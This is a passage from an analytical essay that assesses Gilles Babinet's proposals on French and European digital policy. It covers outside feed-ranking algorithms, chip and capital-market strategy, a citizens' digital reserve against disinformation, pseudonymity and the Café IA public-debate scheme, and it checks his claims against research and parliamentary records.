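Babinet also proposed letting users replace a social network's ranking algorithm with one of their choice. Social networks have far more posts than anyone can read, so they rank them, usually by how likely the user is to react. Under the proposal, a newspaper could offer a ranking that favours local news, for instance, and a university could offer one that favours long articles on science. The DSA does not require this and only obliges the largest platforms to offer one ranking that does not rely on profiling the user.

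He thought that publishing an algorithm was not enough. When people ask why Twitter shows them certain posts, he said, the company refers them to code that it released four years ago and has since covered with other layers. (Twitter released the code in March 2023, so it was about two years old.) He complained that Twitter showed him only far-right posts, although he had no far-right sympathies. A deputy from the far-right Rassemblement national (RN) rebuked him for bringing his political opinions into the discussion.

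On Bluesky, one of his two examples, anyone can set up a server that runs their own ranking. When a user opens a feed that uses this ranking, Bluesky's software gets an ordered list of post identifiers from the server and displays those posts. Mastodon, his other example, mostly shows posts in chronological order, so its users do without a recommendation algorithm rather than switching to a different one.

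It would be harder on Facebook. Bluesky's posts are public, but an outside algorithm on Facebook would need access to posts meant only for friends and, to rank them well, a record of what the user had read. Facebook once gave outside apps broad access to such data, and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained information on as many as 87 million people. Lawmakers would also have to decide who pays for the outside ranking and who is liable if it promotes illegal posts. The platforms would resist, because their ranking keeps people looking at advertisements.

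Even if all this were settled, people might not switch. Champain said that alternatives such as Bluesky had trouble attracting the public. The deputy Laurent Mazaury suggested that people are drawn to what shocks them, in which case some would choose a worse feed than their current one.

Some evidence supports Babinet. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of about 1,250 American users without the company's help. Over ten days, people who saw fewer posts hostile to democracy or to the other party became about two points warmer towards that party on a hundred-point scale. The effect is small, but an outsider's ranking produced it. However, the participants had agreed to join a study and had not sought a calmer feed themselves.

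### Chips, capital and the single market

At the 2024 seminar, Babinet complained that talk of sovereignty had brought contempt for markets. He argued that countries gain by specialising, and that it was unrealistic to tell Europeans they would make chips again when European industrial plans had produced only one success, Airbus, in seventy years. He thought Europe should specialise in combining AI with environmental services.

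Europe has had more than one success. In 2025 Champain pointed to GSM, the European mobile-phone standard that much of the world adopted. But Babinet's doubts about chips have held up well. In July 2024 the Commission forecast that the EU would have 11.7% of the world chip market in 2030, against an official target of 20%. The European Court of Auditors quoted that forecast in its report of April 2025. In July 2025 Intel cancelled its planned factory in Magdeburg. Europe's strongest company in the sector, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, the kind of specialisation Babinet recommends.

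Three years earlier he had sounded more favourable to industrial policy. In the sovereignty hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 72* (2021), he listed microprocessors, cybersecurity and education among the long-term questions on which Europe needed a strong vision. He also wanted public research funding on the model of DARPA, the American defence research agency. He didn't promise chip factories, so the later remark is only a change of emphasis. He thought sovereignty could only come from a political project and now depended on technology.

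By June 2025 he was speaking mostly about money and market size. He told the deputies that investments in AI had grown from tens of millions of dollars to tens of billions, and that European funds could not keep up. He therefore wanted a single European capital market and funded pensions, in which workers' contributions are invested. France mostly pays pensions out of current workers' contributions, so a generation of workers would have to pay for its parents' pensions while saving for its own.

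Babinet said the other obstacle was that a European start-up has to begin again in each country. His example was Doctolib, a French medical booking company, which had to start from nothing in Germany. He said American firms have one set of internet rules because Al Gore barred the states from legislating on the internet in 1993. There is no such ban, and California, for example, passed its own privacy law in 2018. Doctolib is also an awkward example, because Germany's language, health insurance and medical profession would differ from France's even if the two countries had identical internet laws.

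But he did not want to leave the market to the largest American firms. At the seminar he called for antitrust policy with political backing, because competition authorities could not take on such companies alone. He accepted that this would mean a clash with the Americans.

### Two cases for sovereignty

In June 2025, two deputies from opposite ends of French politics thought Babinet was missing the main problem. Guillaume Bigot of the Rassemblement National (RN) said that American platforms impose their terms on millions of French-speaking creators and can take away their income overnight. He wanted France to build its own platforms instead of endlessly adding rules.

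Babinet replied that it was too late to build another social network like the existing ones. He said the French search engine Qwant had failed to overcome Google's twenty-year lead, and the dominant firms' algorithms were too sophisticated to compete with directly. He expected AI to produce new kinds of social network, which he thought would give European firms an opening if they could find the capital. His reply addresses the proposal to copy YouTube, but it doesn't help a creator who loses an income in the meantime. Resolving Bigot's complaint would require a right of appeal against the platform, which the DSA already partly provides.

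Sophia Chikirou of the left-wing party La France insoumise asked who owned the means of producing, distributing and storing data. She objected to keeping health and local-government records on servers owned by American companies, which remain subject to American law. She also proposed a free minimum internet service and licences for platforms, like those for broadcasters.

Babinet was open to the free service. On licences, he said that the GDPR and the DSA already set conditions, which Europe should enforce, and warned that overly strict conditions could lead to censorship. On storage, he mentioned the EU's planned certification scheme for cloud services but did not see the problem, because the location of data has no effect on a platform's algorithms.

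That is true, but Chikirou had asked about foreign access to the data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order a company under American jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever the servers are. Six days after the hearing, a senior Microsoft France executive told a Sénat inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without French approval. Babinet had acknowledged the intelligence risk at a 2021 hearing, where his co-president, Françoise Mercadal-Delasalles, went further and said that organisations should spread their vital data among several suppliers and keep enough expertise to build systems themselves.

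Babinet's account of the DSA also supports a better argument for Chikirou and Bigot than either of them used. If the Commission hesitates to fine American companies because it fears Washington, then dependence on those companies makes European law harder to enforce, and specialisation would leave much of that dependence in place. In 2026, Michallet and Garnier combined the two approaches. They wanted deeper European capital markets, as Babinet did, but also a public operator to protect firms' sensitive data.

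## Democracy, citizens and the council's work on AI

On 4 June 2025 Babinet opened his evidence to the foreign affairs committee by admitting that he had long been wrong to believe the internet would strengthen democracy. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025) records that he traced this belief to the 1990s, when the Berlin Wall had just fallen and writers such as the American columnist Thomas Friedman expected technology to spread democracy. Events around the start of the 2010s changed the general view, and his too. He still valued social networks as an alternative source of news, especially when a few owners control much of the press, but he thought AI was making these networks more dangerous.

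### Anger and disinformation

Babinet blames the platforms' business model. They sell advertising, so they favour posts that bring traffic over posts that improve the debate, and hostile governments exploit this. Disinformation campaigns used to need people to write the posts, but he warned that automated systems were taking over. He also had a recent example of platforms rewarding a quarrel. Two days earlier, he had told a parliamentary inquiry into TikTok that democracy "is not soluble in social networks as they stand". He said that trolls took the sentence out of context and that he received thousands of hostile comments presenting him as an opponent of democracy.

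He told the deputies that Stanford studies had found that social networks amplify a hateful post six to eight times more than a reasoned one. He named no study, and the figure is far above those in the best-known research. Smitha Milli and colleagues, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), compared the political posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for people with those they would have seen in chronological order. Of the posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, against 52% in the chronological feed. *The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018), a famous MIT study, found that true stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Babinet may have confused this finding about false news with one about hateful posts.

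Babinet said that amplification largely explains why debate has become so polarised. He was probably right that it contributes but overstated how much. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election, and the users became no less polarised.

Babinet's history of Russian disinformation was also shaky. He attributed it to a "Gerasimov doctrine" dating from the 2000s, but General Valery Gerasimov published the article that inspired the phrase in 2013. Mark Galeotti, the British analyst who coined the phrase, later apologised for it because Gerasimov was mostly describing what he thought the West was doing. Russian campaigns are real, but their effect is hard to measure. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) found that 1% of the American Twitter users they studied received 70% of the exposure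 to Russian accounts in 2016, and that the exposure had no measurable effect on attitudes or votes. AI may change this by making campaigns cheaper and more convincing. Laurent Guimier, a journalist who spoke alongside Babinet, pointed out that automatic translation lets a foreign government address immigrant communities in their own languages.

### A "Swiss army" of citizens

Babinet wants more money for Viginum, the state service that detects foreign interference online. But he thinks any official body that polices disinformation will face accusations of interference itself. His long-term solution is a body of citizens that would sit between the executive and the population. He compares it to the Swiss army. Its members would decide, on the public's behalf, what counts as foreign interference. They would also help develop the state's algorithms, look for bugs and correct biases.

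He had made the second half of this proposal a year earlier, at a Paris city hearing on 20 March 2024. According to Ville de Paris' *Auditions d'acteurs du secteur de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2024), he wanted citizens to govern public algorithms, and perhaps design them, so that they would be the state rather than confront it. He feared that resentment would grow as the technology became more complex, and said that badly digitised public services had already helped provoke the Gilets jaunes protests.

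Babinet used Parcoursup, the national platform that allocates university places, as an example at both hearings. As he noted, it contains no AI. Each course ranks its applicants, often with a scoring formula, and the national software then applies quotas, for instance for students on grants, and sends out the offers. The ministry published the national code in 2018, but the courses' rankings decide much of the result. *Le service public à l'épreuve de l'intelligence artificielle* (Agnoux, Theuret and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sciences Po Bordeaux, a political-science school, wrote its own formula as an alternative to the one the ministry supplies. In 2023 the ministry's formula rated 3% of applicants from the Cordées de la réussite, a programme for disadvantaged pupils, as admissible, compared with 19% under the school's formula.

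A panel of citizens could have found that gap, which supports Babinet's idea. But the panel could not work out which formula is right by debugging, because that depends on how far admissions should make up for disadvantage. Somebody has to make that choice and be accountable for it. Babinet's other regular example, OpenFisca, is a poor one. In Paris he called it one of the state's "black boxes", but it is open-source software for calculating taxes and benefits, so anyone can read its code.

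He did not tell the deputies who would choose the members, and the Swiss comparison doesn't make this clearer. Switzerland conscripts men from every part of society into an army that the government controls. Babinet wants a body independent of the government and hopes it will grow out of Café IA, which depends on volunteers. Volunteers are rarely a cross-section of the country. When the successor council consulted the public online in the winter of 2025–26, 45% of the 6,122 participants were managers or professionals and 0.4% were manual workers, according to the Direction interministérielle de la transformation publique's *Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique* (2026). Manual workers make up nearly a fifth of employed people in France. Drawing names by lot, as for a jury, would produce a more representative group, but few of those chosen could read code or trace a network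 of fake accounts.

The body's powers are just as unclear. A 2016 French law already requires public bodies to tell people when an algorithm helps decide their case, explain the criteria and publish a list of the algorithms they use, but few comply. The family-benefits agency scores 13 million households to decide whom to check for errors and fraud, and it has refused to publish the settings, citing an exemption for anti-fraud work. Citizens on the body would get the same refusal if they had no legal right to the information. Judging foreign interference would be even harder, since the evidence often comes from the intelligence services. If the state vets members before showing them secrets, it also decides who sits on the body.

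On 5 June, the day after the hearing, Babinet described a different arrangement to Émilie Agnoux in an interview for the report on public services. He now spoke of a cyber-reserve "halfway between public officials and citizens", supporting the state in five fields:

- **Public digital services:** making them easier to use and less biased.
- **Online behaviour:** a citizens' version of Arcom, the broadcasting and internet regulator, to encourage respectful conduct.
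- **Disinformation:** an enlarged Viginum.
- **Defence:** intelligence, counter-espionage and cyberdefence, on the model of Ukraine's volunteers.
- **Inclusion:** reaching people who don't use digital tools.

His model was the armed forces ministry's digital reserve, whose members sign a contract for a set number of days. Such a reserve is much easier to organise, and it solves the skills problem because the state can train reservists and give them harder tasks as they qualify. However, it gives up the independence that was the reason for the proposal. Reservists under contract to a ministry are useful for fixing its software, but the public has little more reason to trust their verdict on interference than an official's.

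There are other ways to earn trust. Babinet told the deputies that some platforms already let users assess posts and that this should go further. On X, volunteers write "Community Notes" correcting misleading posts, and the software shows a note only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. This makes a partisan takeover difficult, whoever the volunteers are, but most notes never get enough agreement to appear. For public algorithms, two officials of the Défenseur des droits, the national ombudsman, argue in Agnoux and colleagues for a right to an explanation of every decision made wholly or partly by an algorithm. This right would help a rejected applicant more quickly than a new institution would, though a panel would be better at spotting a bias that slightly affects thousands of people.

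In the interview, Babinet had also moved far from his earlier views on American technology. He wanted the state to switch to open-source software, adopt a sovereign cloud and ban certain tools "such as Microsoft's". The day before, he had told Sophia Chikirou he saw no problem with where data are stored, and in 2021 he had wanted everyone to be able to use the largest cloud providers. He said officials were already using generative AI without telling their employers, which risked leaking data, and he called for clear rules. He also proposed a chief technology officer who would report to the Prime Minister and meet him every month.

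### Pseudonyms and digital identity

Babinet firmly opposes ending pseudonymity online. He told the deputies that the freedom to speak without revealing one's identity was almost a constitutional principle. But he supports digital identity for public services, as long as strong safeguards prevent abuse of the data. He said 23 of the 27 EU countries had already adopted it.

These positions are compatible because a tax office needs to know who is filing a return, but a social network does not need to know who is posting. French law already requires online services to keep data that can identify their users, and a judge can order them to hand it over, so a pseudonym does not protect someone who makes threats. EU law also requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. Its use must be voluntary, and it must let people create pseudonyms.

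At the same hearing, Vincent Champain wanted a system of pseudonyms that would deny robots and foreign trolls the rights of real people. Someone would have to check that a real person is behind each pseudonym. Babinet supported digital identity only in public services and did not explain how a platform should make that check, although he had just warned that automated accounts could overwhelm democratic debate.

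### Café IA

Café IA grew out of public debates that the council had been holding around the country. Babinet said at the Paris hearing that there had been about a hundred. He held three very informal ones himself during his previous summer holiday, part of which he spent going from village to village in the Vaucluse and the Drôme. People told him they feared losing their jobs and their autonomy, an Orwellian state and environmental damage.

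Babinet thought these fears were largely fantasies and faded when someone explained how AI works. He told the hearing that some experts wanted a moratorium on AI, naming Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, while others wanted to continue developing it. In 2023 Bengio had signed an open letter calling for a pause, but Hinton had not. Babinet said he was rather optimistic, but he thought nobody could yet know who was right, so France should start regulating AI and help as many people as possible understand it.

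The organisers go where people already meet, which is why Babinet was attached to the word "café". They work through local groups, such as pensioners' clubs, schools and professional associations, and offer each a programme suited to its members. They can also bring in an expert and handle the logistics, but they want the group to carry on by itself. In March 2024, the AI Commission made public debate on AI the first of its 25 recommendations.

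After the minister asked him to extend Café IA in June 2025, Babinet gave a target of 2 million people by 2027. That is about 3% of the French population, less than the 4% of Finns who, by his account, had seen their country's free online course on AI. With twenty people at each face-to-face meeting, Café IA would need 100,000 meetings to reach the target, a thousand times as many as the council's original debates.

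The scheme has grown, but the figures don't show by how much. In February 2026, *Les actualités du dispositif Conseiller numérique* (2026), a newsletter from the ANCT, the state agency for local development, reported that more than a thousand people had taken the training course for running a Café IA. Each of them would have to hold a hundred meetings of twenty people to reach the target. The agency was also adding a course on helping the public to use AI, with practice in generating text, images and video. Another ANCT newsletter lists teaching materials that Café IA made with public bodies such as the research institute Inria, the media regulator Arcom and the environment agency Ademe.

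Babinet gave no budget for the extension in his interview. The scheme relies on local associations, public agencies and publicly funded digital advisers, so they must bear part of its cost. The number of people trained does not measure what the public learns. In Paris, Babinet's evidence that the debates worked was that people thanked him and said they would see things differently. A proper evaluation would test participants' understanding before and some months after, and compare the results with those of similar people who did not attend.

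It should also ask whether participants can change anything. The government has its own reasons for supporting such meetings, as it wants to spread AI throughout society and help the French adapt (Comité interministériel de l'intelligence artificielle, *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA*, 2025). Three associations of local authorities and digital officials wanted something stronger. The think tank Renaissance Numérique (2024) quotes their call to make AI "a subject of public debate before any general deployment" and says that 30 local authorities had joined. A debate held before deployment can end in a decision not to deploy AI, but Babinet told the Paris councillors that firms and public bodies would adopt it on a massive scale in any case.

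Some of the fears have a basis. At the same hearing, Babinet said that American translators and graphic designers were already losing work. When a Green councillor worried that the city would use AI to cut staff, he replied that jobs in the public service were secondary to providing the service, though he doubted that their number would fall. The 2026 consultation also casts doubt on his idea that fear comes from ignorance. Participants aged 18 to 25 belong to the generation that uses AI most, yet 61% of them were anxious about digital technology and AI, compared with 45% of those over 65. The participants chose to take part, so these figures aren't representative of the country.

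### Whose ideas were they?

Café IA is the best evidence of Babinet's influence, because he helped take the idea from the council to the government. He had already pursued the same aim at the Institut Montaigne, where he helped start *Objectif IA*, a free online course. He then promoted Café IA as the council's co-president, sat on the commission that recommended public debate, and took charge of extending the scheme nationwide.

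It is unclear whether Babinet came up with Café IA himself. In Paris he presented it as the council's recommendation, and he had led only three of its hundred or so debates. Louis Magnes, the council's head of advocacy, was also at the hearing, but the minutes don't record anything he said, so they can't show what the staff contributed. Françoise Mercadal-Delasalles had told deputies in 2021 that the council's job was to ask how technology affects people's relationship to knowledge and institutions, which leads naturally to public discussion. The local authorities' campaign shows that the idea was also popular outside the council.

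The evidence is weaker for his views on public algorithms. In March 2024 he called for citizens to govern them. The council organised public debates around the AI summit of February 2025 and described them in *IA la voie citoyenne*, now on the website of its successor, CIANum. The first debate, on the place of citizens when public bodies use AI, covered the citizens' conventions on AI in Paris and Rennes, automated decisions about benefits, transparency and access to rights.

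This resembles Babinet's concern, but others shared it. The CESE's *On a un besoin de débat démocratique par rapport à ces choix* (2024) records that in September 2024 another council member, the lawyer Adrien Basdevant, asked for democratic debate on how to account for decisions made with algorithms. Jean Cattan, the council's secretary general, co-hosted the debate at the summit. He and the computer scientist Serge Abiteboul had already argued in *Nous sommes les réseaux sociaux* (2022) that society should have a say in how social networks moderate posts. The staff may have influenced Babinet on these questions at least as much as he influenced them.

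His economic ideas had less influence on the council's work. *Civilisation numérique* was a general book about technology and society, *IA la voie citoyenne* was about public participation, and a council report of April 2025, announced in an ANCT newsletter, was about digital advisers and the spread of Café IA. None of the three was mainly about joining industrial data, which is central to his argument about productivity. He told the Paris hearing that he "personally" had reservations about the AI Act, which suggests that he was not giving the council's view.

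He had more success with economics at the AI Commission. He says its members hesitated for a long time to mention pension funds as a way to finance digital companies, because they feared looking like free-market ideologues, and that he fought to include them. He is the only source for this story, but it is specific, and he repeated the proposal to deputies a year later. This is also the only disagreement he said he had won.

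### What the successor council kept

The successor council works on many of the same subjects. In its *Note d'intention*, the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique plans to study AI's effects on jobs, Europe's dependence on foreign technology, the attention economy, reliable information, digital inclusion and the environment. It gives particular priority to protecting children online, which was not one of Babinet's main themes. Most of these subjects were common government concerns by 2025, so the overlap is weak evidence of Babinet's influence.

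The programme does not mention Café IA or a citizens' reserve. Anne Bouverot, one of the two new co-presidents, had also co-chaired the AI Commission, so she is unlikely to object to Café IA. A simpler explanation for its omission is that Babinet's mission is now responsible for it. No such mission is responsible for the reserve.

The new council still consulted the public in 2025–26. Asked what the state should do first, 58% of participants chose educating people about digital technology and AI, which supports the idea behind Café IA, and 54% chose tougher penalties for companies that break the rules. The published summary says that three in four saw a danger to democracy, but the figures in its table add up to 84%, including 53% who thought other threats were greater. Participants also wanted the council to publish all its reports and stay independent of politicians and companies, and they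 cared more about this than about taking a direct part in its work.
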